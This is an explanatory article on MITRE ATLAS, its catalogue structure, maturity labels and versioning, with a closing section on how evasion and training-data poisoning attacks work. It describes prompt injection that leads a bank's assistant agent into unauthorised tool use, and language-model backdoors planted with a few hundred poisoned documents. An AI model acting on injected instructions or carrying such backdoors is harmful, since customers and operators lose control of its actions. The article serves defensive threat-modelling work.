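# MITRE ATLAS and attacker-based threat modelling for machine-learning systems

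## Threat modelling and the origins of MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. MITRE, a not-for-profit research organisation in the United States, maintains it and modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's older and much larger catalogue of attacks on computer networks. Each kind of attacker behaviour in ATLAS has a name, an identifier and a description, with links to known cases and any known defences. Security teams use it to work out how someone might attack a system, then to plan tests and choose defences.

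### Threat models

Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system might be attacked. It produces a threat model, a structured account of what the system must protect, who might attack it, and by which paths. A threat model for a payroll server might fit on a page. The salary records have to stay private and correct. The likely attackers are criminals after money, or possibly an employee with a grudge, and they would probably start with a phishing email, a reused password or an unpatched web server. From each starting point, the modeller traces an attack path, the ordered series of techniques that leads from the attacker's initial access to the harm. The paths are the useful part of the model because a defender who blocks one technique stops the later ones that depend on it.

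Some threat-modelling methods are very general. Microsoft's STRIDE sorts threats into six broad kinds, such as spoofing and tampering, and Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain divides an intrusion into successive stages. At the other extreme, exploit databases record specific holes in specific versions of programs. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) place the older catalogue, ATT&CK, between the two in *MITRE ATT&CK*, the paper that sets out its design. They argue that general models help with understanding an attacker's overall aims but cannot show how one action leads to the next, or which log or setting would catch it. Exploit records, in their view, are specific but far removed from the circumstances in which anyone would use the exploit.

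With machine learning, the risk also depends on how much the attacker knows and can access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage in a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), access to a model ranges from full knowledge of its internals to access only to the physical place where the system collects its data. With only physical access, an attacker can put a sticker on a stop sign to make a car's vision system classify it as a speed limit sign, an example Charles Clancy of MITRE Labs gave in an interview on MITRE's site.

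### The parts an attacker can reach

Suppose a bank runs an assistant that answers customers' questions and can also block a lost card. The model behind it learned its behaviour from training data, so anyone who can insert records into that data can change how the model later behaves. This attack is called data poisoning. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An intruder who copies the weights has the model and can study it in private, and one who can alter them can leave a hidden fault in place.

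Most outsiders can reach a model only through its query interface, the web page or programming interface (API) through which people send inputs and receive outputs. This access is enough for several kinds of attack. An attacker can craft inputs that the model misreads, for example by altering a malicious file until a malware detector lets it through. An attacker can also steal a model without access to its weights by sending it many queries, recording the answers and training an imitation on them. Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

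The bank's assistant probably uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers with the help of documents fetched from a database. This is often a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. Anyone who can edit those documents can add text that the model may read. Prompt injection is called indirect when it comes through content the model reads, and the customer who asked the question may never see the injected text.

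Tools make these risks worse because an injected instruction can then cause an action, not just a bad answer. A language model that acts through tools, for example by sending email or running code, is an agent, and the assistant becomes one once it can block a card. MITRE describes agents as potentially valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

The bank is also exposed through its software supply chain, which includes the code libraries, ready-trained models, datasets and packaged software that its developers download from others. If one of these has been tampered with, the developers will have brought it in themselves, believing it was safe. Teams that build models also run systems that ordinary office networks lack, and ATLAS lists model registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines among the places an intruder may go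 next.

### ATT&CK

ATT&CK came out of an attempt to get better at detecting intruders. In 2010 MITRE set up a heavily monitored research environment called FMX in a live part of its own corporate network. One team played the attacker while another assumed the attacker was already inside and searched the monitoring data for traces. This is a red-team exercise, an authorised attack on one's own system to find out what an attacker could achieve. The FMX exercises used the stricter form, adversary emulation, which reproduces the documented behaviour of real attackers.

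According to Strom and colleagues, the researchers measured their progress by asking: "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" To answer this, they needed a list of the documented behaviour, organised so that both teams used the same terms in the same way. They drew up the first version in September 2013. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it covered the common methods used against Windows office networks by advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that enter a network and stay there. MITRE published the catalogue in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

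Most ATT&CK entries are based on published reports of real intrusions. Strom and colleagues wanted to exclude attacks that work in theory but are too difficult or not useful enough for attackers to bother with. They include some published red-team research because attackers have been known to adopt it. They acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and that reports about Linux and Mac systems are scarcer than those about Windows. ATT&CK records what people noticed and were willing to share, so a behaviour's absence from it is weak evidence that nobody does it.

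In the catalogue, a tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as gaining initial access. A technique is a general way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a narrower form of the technique. A procedure is how someone carried out a technique in a particular case.

When an intruder who has broken into one office computer wants passwords that will open others, the tactic is Credential Access. The technique is OS Credential Dumping, copying stored credentials out of the operating system. One of its sub-techniques is LSASS Memory, named after the Windows process that handles logins and holds credentials in memory. In the example of a procedure that Strom and colleagues give, the hacking group APT28 uses PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, to inject code into that process and read the credentials. A procedure can span several entries, and this one also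 falls under PowerShell and Process Injection.

The difference between a technique and a procedure causes problems when a team reports its coverage, meaning the share of relevant techniques or procedures that it has tested, can detect or has mitigated. A detection rule that recognises APT28's script may well miss an intruder who extracts the same passwords with a different program, so a team that marks the whole technique as covered because of that rule overestimates its coverage. Strom and colleagues call coverage of every technique unrealistic. They think the same of covering every procedure within a single technique, since nobody can know all the procedures in advance.

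Deciding which techniques get their own entry in ATT&CK is a matter of judgement. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website through its input fields, is very common but has no separate entry. Strom and colleagues file it under Exploit Public-Facing Application because defenders detect and prevent its many forms in much the same way. Process Injection, which hides malicious code inside a harmless running program, has its own entry because many groups use it and it works differently enough from related techniques.

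MITRE released version 20 on 13 October 2026. Its main section, Enterprise, covers office networks and cloud services and has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It also has 44 mitigations, which are defensive measures linked to the techniques they counter. Separate sections for mobile devices and industrial control systems have 78 techniques each. These figures are hard to compare with the 96 techniques of 2015 because MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020 partly to reduce the number of techniques. Tactics, like attackers' goals, change less often. MITRE added Impact in 2019 to cover sabotage such as ransomware and disk wiping, and split Defense Evasion in two in April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026) for that month.

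### What ATT&CK left out

ATT&CK describes how outsiders break into networks and what they do once inside. In 2020 it had no techniques for attacks on machine-learning systems that require no break-in, malware or stolen password. For example, someone can plant bad examples on a public website from which a company gathers training data, without ever touching the company's network. A doctored image reaches a classifier by the same route as every other image, and the person copying a model through its interface may be a paying customer. Analysts therefore could not map these attacks, that is, assign catalogue identifiers to the observed or imagined attacker behaviour. Version 20 of ATT&CK has since added some AI-focused techniques.

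Machine-learning systems also have a different kind of weakness. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), the introduction to the first version of the AI catalogue, distinguishes ordinary vulnerabilities, which belong to specific software or hardware, from those that stem from inherent limitations of the learning algorithms. A vendor can usually patch a faulty program, but no equivalent patch can guarantee that a classifier never misreads a crafted input. Defenders therefore have to consider the attacker's whole route and where else along it they could intervene.

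Microsoft and MITRE published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix ("ML" for machine learning) on 22 October 2020, with help from eleven other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) makes the case for it with a survey of 28 businesses, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Security analysts in particular tended to think of the risk as futuristic. The sample was small and Microsoft had an interest in the result, so the proportion is a rough indication at best. The announcement also cited a Gartner forecast from 2019 that 30% of AI cyberattacks through 2022 would use poisoned training data, model theft or crafted inputs, a share that no one had measured.

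The matrix used ATT&CK's layout so that analysts would not have to learn a new one. It was reasonable to rely on their familiarity with ATT&CK. MITRE (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organisations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations. Blake Strom, who was first author on the ATT&CK paper, is also listed among the Microsoft contributors to the matrix.

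Microsoft and MITRE filled it with attacks that they had vetted as effective against production systems, and Microsoft's own experience shaped the contents. Microsoft had found that attackers stole models as a step towards evading them. Somebody with a copy of a model can practise on it until an input gets through. Attackers also combined the new methods with old ones, such as phishing and lateral movement, the step from one compromised machine to the next. An attack path against an AI system can therefore include techniques from both catalogues, and a team that models only the AI part will miss steps such as the initial phishing email.

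Opinions at MITRE differed on how urgent the danger was. In the interview with MITRE, Clancy called the risks of AI "often overstated" and said that AI is not typically the first avenue for adversaries, least of all against critical infrastructure. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed MITRE's AI centre, still argued for starting early, because the builders of the early internet had left security for later and everyone had suffered the consequences since. Rodriguez also argued for building on real cases, because people who try to imagine every possible attack "never get anywhere".

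### ATLAS from 2021 to 2026

MITRE launched the catalogue under the name ATLAS, with its own website, in June 2021. The release notes (MITRE, 2021) list 16 tactics, 14 of them taken from ATT&CK. The other two are now called AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. In the first, attackers try to gain some degree of access to a model, even if only through a product that uses it. In the second, they prepare the attack, for instance by training a stand-in model to practise on. They can do some of this preparation offline on their own machines, where the victim has little chance of interfering.

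The launch version also had 13 case studies. An ATLAS case study breaks one attack into steps and lists the tactic and technique used in each. It covers either an incident, which is a real attack, or an exercise, which is a demonstration by researchers or a red team. MITRE (2023) highlights an incident in which an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial-recognition system caused losses of more than $77 million.

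ATLAS moved some way from ATT&CK's preference for observed intrusions by accepting exercises so freely. Users need to know what kind of evidence supports a technique, so since September 2025 the data file has included a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, and Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

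ATLAS launched before ChatGPT existed. By November 2023, MITRE and Microsoft had updated the catalogue to cover systems that incorporate large language models, such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of which concern AI agents and were developed with the security company Zenity. They include planting false content in an agent's memory and using an agent's own tools to send data out. The release also changed an older entry, LLM Plugin Compromise, to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

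In February 2026, MITRE published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight (MITRE, 2026). The team mapped the attack patterns to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers depend on and where a defence would help most. Much of ATLAS's recent growth has come from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with member companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with helping to develop or update more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. MITRE now issues a new release of ATLAS every month.

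| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (v2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 (v5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | – | – | – |

The first two rows come from MITRE's release notes. The third comes from an outside index of the data file that MITRE (2026) issued in May. The 101 techniques in that row almost certainly exclude sub-techniques, because techniques and sub-techniques together already totalled 112 in September 2025. The July 2026 release still has 16 tactics.

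The dates in the data file help explain the dip to 15 tactics. Over several years, MITRE seems to have replaced the tactics it imported in 2021 with its own versions, rewritten for AI. Ten of these date from January 2022, and the last, Lateral Movement, dates from October 2025, a month after the release that had 15 tactics.

The number of ATLAS techniques rose by about half in eight months, while the number in ATT&CK's Enterprise section went from 222 to 227 between April and October 2026. An ATLAS mapping therefore goes out of date much faster than an ATT&CK one, and a coverage figure without a release number is hard to interpret even a year later. The two catalogues can also diverge in structure. Three months after ATT&CK split Defense Evasion, ATLAS still had it as a single tactic, so a team that maps one attack path in both will find that the tactics no longer match.

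## How the ATLAS catalogue is organised

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and as a data file that people and programs can read. The website is easier to browse, but anyone who wants to count, filter or compare entries needs the file. In release 2026.07, the file opens with a header that gives the release number. Each tactic, technique and mitigation then has its own record, and a long list of relationships links the records.

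Every identifier begins with AML, short for adversarial machine learning. The letters after it show the type of record: TA for a tactic, T for a technique, M for a mitigation and CS for a case study. A sub-technique adds three digits to the number of its technique. For example, AML.T0051 is LLM Prompt Injection and AML.T0051.001 is the indirect form. Names alone do not always identify a record. Two sub-techniques are called "Models", one about attackers acquiring public models and the other about publishing poisoned ones.

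### The 16 tactics

ATLAS lists its tactics roughly in the order of an attack, from learning about a target to doing damage. Their identifiers are not numbered in this order, so AI Model Access comes fourth but is AML.TA0000.

| | Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do | An example from ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the attack | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets |
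| 2 | Resource Development | Obtain or build tools, accounts and infrastructure | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts |
| 3 | Initial Access | Get a first foothold in the system | Phishing |
| 4 | AI Model Access | Gain some level of access to a model | AI-Enabled Product or Service |
| 5 | Execution | Run malicious code or instructions | LLM Prompt Injection |
| 6 | Persistence | Keep the foothold through restarts and password changes | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
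| 7 | Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | Escape to Host |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| 9 | Credential Access | Steal account names, passwords and keys | RAG Credential Harvesting |
| 10 | Discovery | Learn how the AI environment is laid out | Discover AI Agent Configuration |
| 11 | Lateral Movement | Move on to other systems | Use Alternate Authentication Material |
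| 12 | Collection | Gather the models and data worth taking | Data from AI Services |
| 13 | AI Attack Staging | Tailor the attack to the target model | Craft Adversarial Data |
| 14 | Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems | AI Service API |
| 15 | Exfiltration | Get the stolen material out | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| 16 | Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data | Denial of AI Service |

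Few attacks use all 16 tactics, and the tactics don't always occur in the listed order. AI Attack Staging is thirteenth, but an attacker with a stand-in model can do much of it before accessing the victim's systems.

The 14 tactics adapted from ATT&CK keep their names, and each record includes the original ATT&CK identifier. In the ATLAS version of Reconnaissance, the attacker looks for details of the victim's AI capabilities and research. The adapted descriptions do not always fit the techniques MITRE lists under them. ATLAS describes Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, but its techniques include deleting messages from a user's chat history and impersonating a trusted person.

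The tactics AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access has four techniques: full access to the model, access through its API, access through a product that contains it, and access to the physical environment from which it takes its data. Every customer who types a question into the bank's assistant has achieved this tactic, so access alone is not a sign of an attack. It is still worth recording because the level of access limits what an attacker can try next.

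MITRE also lists two techniques under AI Attack Staging, Generate Deepfakes and Generate Malicious Commands, in which AI is the attacker's tool rather than the target. The record for Generate Malicious Commands cites the hacking group APT28, whose LAMEHUG malware used a model hosted on the public repository Hugging Face.

### What a technique record contains

Active Scanning, which means probing a victim's systems for information, is a good record to start with because it uses all the main fields.

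| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0006 |
| Name | Active Scanning |
| Description | Three paragraphs on what active scanning is, what attackers scan for and what the information may lead to |
| Platforms | Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI, Enterprise |
| Maturity | Realized |
| ATT&CK reference | T1595 |
| Created | 13 May 2021 |
| Modified | 27 May 2026 |

The second paragraph of the description first covers the conventional method of scanning for open ports to find out which services a victim runs. It then describes a method specific to AI, in which attackers can email an organisation's service addresses and check the replies for signs that an agent manages the inbox.

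Descriptions also distinguish similar techniques, which analysts who map by name alone will confuse. Suppose an agent picks up a malicious instruction while using one of its tools. If the attacker planted the text in a database that the tool searches, the technique is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. If the agent fetched the text directly from the attacker's website, it is Drive-by Compromise. If the tool itself is malicious and was designed to return the text, it is AI Agent Tool Poisoning. The defender has to fix a different thing in each case, even though the agent may behave identically in all three.

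The platform field shows which kinds of system a technique applies to. Predictive AI, such as a malware detector, classifies or scores its inputs. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and Agentic AI acts through tools. Enterprise covers the ordinary computing around the model, including accounts, servers and email.

Filtering the catalogue by platform is reasonable for a first reading, but it is a poor way to decide what to leave out of a threat model because some entries lack labels for platforms that their descriptions cover. If a team protecting an agent kept only the entries labelled Agentic AI, it would miss Drive-by Compromise, which has only the Enterprise label even though its description covers agents that read malicious web pages. It would also miss the sub-technique Web Session Cookie, which has only the Predictive AI label although its text is largely about chat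 histories and agent control panels.

Only 37 of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques reference an ATT&CK technique. These references point to related techniques, which are not necessarily equivalent. For example, AI Service Proxies, which covers services that resell access to AI models, references the same ATT&CK entry as Serverless, which covers a type of cloud hosting. Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion both reference T1211, and one of those references is almost certainly a mistake. A team converting an ATLAS mapping into an ATT&CK one can use these references to find candidates, but somebody has to check them.

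A large majority of the technique records have the same modification date, 27 May 2026, which suggests a bulk edit. The date is therefore little help in determining when the substance of an entry last changed. The record for one mitigation, Generative AI Model Alignment, has a last-modified date of July 2025 but cites papers from 2026.

### How the records are joined

ATLAS stores the link between a technique and its tactic as a relationship, separate from the technique record. Each relationship has a source, a target and a type. The type "achieves" joins a technique to a tactic, "specializes" joins a sub-technique to its parent, and "sequences" gives each tactic its place from 1 to 16.

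Relationships also link techniques to mitigations and case studies. The mitigation record for Generative AI Guardrails, for example, describes the defence, classes it as a technical AI measure and lists the phases of a system's life in which it applies. The techniques it counters are stored separately, as relationships. Each step in a case study is linked to a technique and to the tactic it served. Keeping the links separate from the records lets a program follow them in either direction, from a technique to its mitigations or from a mitigation to the techniques it counters.

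A technique can have several "achieves" relationships because attackers use the same action for different ends. AI Agent Tool Invocation has three, to Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the bank's assistant reads. If the assistant runs a command for the attacker, the tactic is Execution. If it uses a tool that customers have no right to use, the tactic is Privilege Escalation, and if that tool gives the attacker access to another of the bank's systems, the tactic is Lateral Movement. An analyst who records only the technique leaves out what the attacker used it to achieve.

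Techniques with several tactics also distort counts. AI Agent Tool Invocation, for example, fills three cells on the matrix, the chart that displays techniques in columns under their tactics. A team that counts cells will get a higher total than one that counts identifiers, and a higher or lower coverage figure depending on which techniques it has dealt with. Counting identifiers is better because it includes each technique only once.

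Some entries have relationships to fewer tactics than their descriptions mention. LLM Prompt Injection is described as a possible initial access vector, but its only relationship is to Execution. Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, a separate technique for planting prompts through channels such as email or a service desk, has relationships to Initial Access and Persistence. An attack path that begins with a malicious email to an agent therefore probably needs both entries.

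Teams can work with the ATLAS data without writing a program to read the file. MITRE's GitHub page has a version of the ATT&CK Navigator, a web application for browsing and annotating the matrix. A team can colour the techniques it has tested, add comments and save the result as a layer. MITRE also provides the catalogue in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, for teams that want to load ATLAS into security software they already use.

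The Knowledge Graph is better for questions that cross several relationships, such as which mitigations counter the techniques in a given case study. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter described it as an interactive way to explore and query ATLAS, and as the source for a planned AI agent. MITRE's GitHub page now includes a repository for an agent that answers questions using the graph. Users should check its answers against the records, as with any language model, and check which release the data in any of these tools comes from.

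### Maturity

The table gives MITRE's definition of each of the three maturity labels and the number of entries with that label in the July 2026 file.

| Label | Definition | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Shown to work in a research or academic setting | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Demonstrated | Shown to be effective in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system | 51 | 41 | 92 |
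| Realized | Used by a threat actor in a real incident targeting an AI-enabled system | 45 | 23 | 68 |
| All | | 101 | 77 | 178 |

About 38% of the entries are Realized, about 52% are Demonstrated and 10% are Feasible. ATLAS is therefore mainly a catalogue of techniques that work on realistic systems, and for most of them MITRE has not recorded a real attack. A single incident is enough for a technique to be labelled Realized, and the labels do not measure how often attackers use a technique, how easy it is or how much harm it does.

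The definition of Realized also requires the incident to have targeted an AI-enabled system. This explains why ATLAS labels OS Credential Dumping, which is common in ordinary intrusions, only Demonstrated. It may also explain why Deepfake-Assisted Phishing is labelled only Feasible, since the victims were people and not AI systems. That label is misleading, because the technique has reportedly been used outside the laboratory. Its record cites several reported frauds, including one in which a deepfake of a finance chief allegedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

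Labels can also differ within one family of techniques. LLM Prompt Injection is labelled Realized, as is its direct form, in which the attacker types the prompt, but the indirect form is labelled Demonstrated. Each parent's label in the file is at least as high as those of its sub-techniques, so a team that maps an attack only to the parent can overstate the evidence for the specific form it has in mind.

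There is less evidence of real attacks on agents than on ordinary computing. Of the 49 entries whose only platform is Enterprise, 22 are Realized, compared with 8 of the 27 whose only platform is Agentic AI. All but one of those 27 entries date from September 2025 or later. Attackers have had little time to use the techniques, and victims little time to notice and report them, so the gap does not show that agents are safer.

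Cunningham and Dotter say that a maturity filter on the ATLAS website helps users to prioritise "emerging versus mature threats". It is useful, for instance, when a team has to decide which defences to pay for first. But if the bank filtered for only Realized techniques, it would not see Indirect prompt injection, RAG Poisoning and AI Agent Tool Invocation, the techniques that an attack on its assistant would be most likely to combine.

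### Renamed entries and changing releases

Monthly releases keep ATLAS current, but they also make old mappings harder to read. The mildest problem is renaming. AML.T0015 is Evade ML Model in an older copy of the catalogue at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, and Evade AI Model in the July release. AML.T0020 is Training Data Poisoning in the July release, although the record for a related sub-technique still has the name Poison Training Data. Anyone who has kept the identifiers can follow these changes easily.

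Sometimes the identifier changes too. An outside summary of MITRE's February 2026 release lists Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool as a new technique. In July it appears as AML.T0115.002, a sub-technique of the new Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, alongside sub-techniques for poisoned datasets and poisoned models. AML.T0019, AML.T0058 and AML.T0104, which seem to have been the separate entries for the three kinds of artefact, have no technique records in the file. A script that looks up one of these identifiers finds neither a record nor a pointer to the replacement. Twelve other numbers below AML.T0115 are also vacant.

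ATT&CK has clearer rules for retired entries. In its April 2026 release notes, MITRE distinguishes revoked entries, which another entry replaces, from deprecated entries, which have no replacement, and deleted entries, which are no longer in the data. MITRE names the replacement for a revoked entry in the notes. Retired entries can return. According to MITRE's October notes, version 20 restored a mobile technique last seen in version 11.

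Links in ATLAS descriptions can also point to the wrong technique. The record for Web Session Cookie mentions Steal Web Session Cookie (AML.T0113), but the link leads to Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103). Readers should compare the name with the identifier before copying either into a report.

The layout of the file has also changed. In the older format, which MITRE describes in the readme of its data repository, a single file called ATLAS.yaml held the whole catalogue, with the tactics and techniques nested inside a matrix. Format 6.0.0 lists the matrix, tactics and techniques side by side and puts the relationships elsewhere. A script written for the old layout may crash or, worse, report that there are no techniques. The format number is independent of the release number, which MITRE has changed from versions such as 5.0.0 to the year and month. The header of the July file still has a modification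 date of 27 May, although some of its records changed on 31 July, so the release number is safer to cite than the date.

ATT&CK changes on its own schedule, with a major release about every six months. According to MITRE's *Version History*, a major release raises the first part of the version number, and smaller releases, mostly to fix typos and data errors, raise the second. MITRE keeps past versions of the ATT&CK website available, so readers can still look up old references.

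In April 2026, ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The July release of ATLAS still has at least 14 techniques under Defense Evasion, so a team that uses both catalogues has to sort them itself. Masquerading, in which an attacker makes a malicious file look harmless, would presumably go under Stealth. Modify AI Agent Configuration is harder to place, because it can mean switching off an agent's safety settings or quietly adding an instruction.

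References between individual techniques have gone stale in the same way. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) reports that ATT&CK made Impersonation a sub-technique of the new T1684, Social Engineering. Three months later, ATLAS still referred to Impersonation by its old ID, T1656.

The overlap between the catalogues is also growing. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report, notes that version 20 of ATT&CK added prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents. ATLAS already had entries for both, but in its July file, which predates version 20, those entries have no references to ATT&CK. For now, a team may find two unlinked identifiers for the same behaviour. A later monthly release of ATLAS could add the links, so checking for one first could save a team from building a conversion table by hand.

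### What to record with a mapping

A mapping should make sense to someone who reads it two years later without the catalogue open. For each step, the team should record the identifier, the full name including the parent technique, the tactic and the maturity label at the time. The mapping also needs a date and the release number of every catalogue used. Saving a copy of the data file is sensible too, because the file is small and the team can check it if people later disagree about what an entry meant.

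The most important thing to keep is a plain description of the behaviour, the procedure. An entry for the bank might read: "AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation; tactic: Privilege Escalation; maturity: Demonstrated; ATLAS 2026.07. Text in a retrieved document made the assistant block a card belonging to another customer." If MITRE later renames, splits or removes AML.T0053, an analyst can use the last sentence to map the behaviour again, rather than having only an obsolete number.

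Each month, teams can compare the new file with the saved one and review only the entries they use whose identifier, parent, tactics or description has changed, rather than redo every mapping. MITRE's ATLAS page on GitHub includes a copy of ATT&CK Sync, which helps organisations bring new versions of ATT&CK into their own systems. A simple file comparison will do the same for ATLAS if both files are in the same format.

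## How attacks on machine-learning systems work

An analyst has to know how an attack works and what access it needs before choosing the right identifier for a step or deciding that a technique cannot apply. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks on AI systems into eleven types by method and matches most of them to ATLAS identifiers. The guide uses ATLAS names from mid-2025, so anyone who takes an identifier from it should look it up in the current release.

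### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, without changing the trained model, so that the model produces a wrong output. The attacker must be able to submit inputs to the model, and knowing its weights makes the attack much easier.

Training relies on a loss function, a measure of error that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The training process adjusts the weights to make the loss small. An evasion attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

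maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, f is the model and L is the loss. The attacker looks for a change δ of size at most ε. For images, ε is often the most that any one pixel may change, set low enough that a person sees no difference.

An attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each number in the input would affect the loss. The attacker moves every number slightly in the direction that raises the loss, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the model gives a wrong answer or the change reaches the limit. To get one particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead.

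Tiny changes to an input can change a model's output because their effects add up. A simple model might multiply each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and classify the image by the total. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, choosing each change to push the total the same way, the total moves by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes. Deep networks are more complicated, but roughly the same reasoning holds for small changes to their inputs.

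When the weights are hidden, the attacker can try many variations and watch how the model's answers change. Alternatively, the attacker can train a stand-in, called a proxy model, on similar data or on the target's own answers, work out the altered input on the proxy, then send it to the target. This often works because models that learned similar tasks from similar data tend to share weaknesses, but it is less reliable than working on the target directly. MITRE points out that organisations often train open-source model designs on their own data, so a research paper or technical blog post by the victim's staff can help an attacker build a more realistic proxy.

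Describing an attack of this kind takes up to three ATLAS entries: Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005), Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) and Evade AI Model (AML.T0015).

The main constraint on an attacker is often what they can change and what the altered input must still do, rather than whether the change is visible. A malware author has to keep the altered file working, and a sticker on a road sign has to fool a camera from several distances and in changing light. Someone trying to get a payment past a bank's fraud model can change the amount and the timing but not the age of the account. Query limits also slow the attack, and retraining the model may stop an altered input from working. A success rate for evasion means little unless it is reported with the permitted change, the attacker's knowledge of the model and the number of queries.

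### Training data poisoning

Poisoning, which ATLAS lists as Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), happens while the model is being trained. The attacker needs a way to add or change training examples. Crude poisoning just makes the model less accurate. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, that the attacker paired with bad behaviour in the poisoned examples. Ordinary tests will probably miss the backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

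Much of the early research assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could do it. The maintainers of large image datasets such as LAION-400M publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and people who want to train a model download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy them and put different images at the old addresses, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's images with the original captions. This is called split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

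Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have spent $60 on domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or a similar dataset, COYO-700M (about 40,000 or 70,000 images, respectively). For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets they examined, and 0.79% of the most exposed one. Earlier experiments had shown that 0.01% was enough to plant a backdoor or cause a chosen error. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker in those experiments could also change the captions, whereas buying a domain gives control of only the images. But the attacker can choose domains whose images already have useful captions.

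The same paper describes frontrunning poisoning, which works on datasets made from periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copying process went through the articles in a documented order. An attacker could therefore predict to the minute when it would reach a page and make a bad edit just beforehand. The edit stays in the copy even after an editor corrects the live page.

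Both attacks have defences that take little effort. If a maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of every file, users can discard any file that has changed, though they will also lose images that a website has only resized or recompressed. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. Copying pages in random order, or waiting before including recent edits, makes frontrunning much harder. In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

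In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that poisoning a language model takes a roughly constant number of documents, rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. Poisoning had looked less practical as models grew, because even 0.01% of a language model's training data is an enormous amount of text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each of which paired a trigger with gibberish. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

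The researchers measured success by comparing the models' output with and without the trigger using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 as noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

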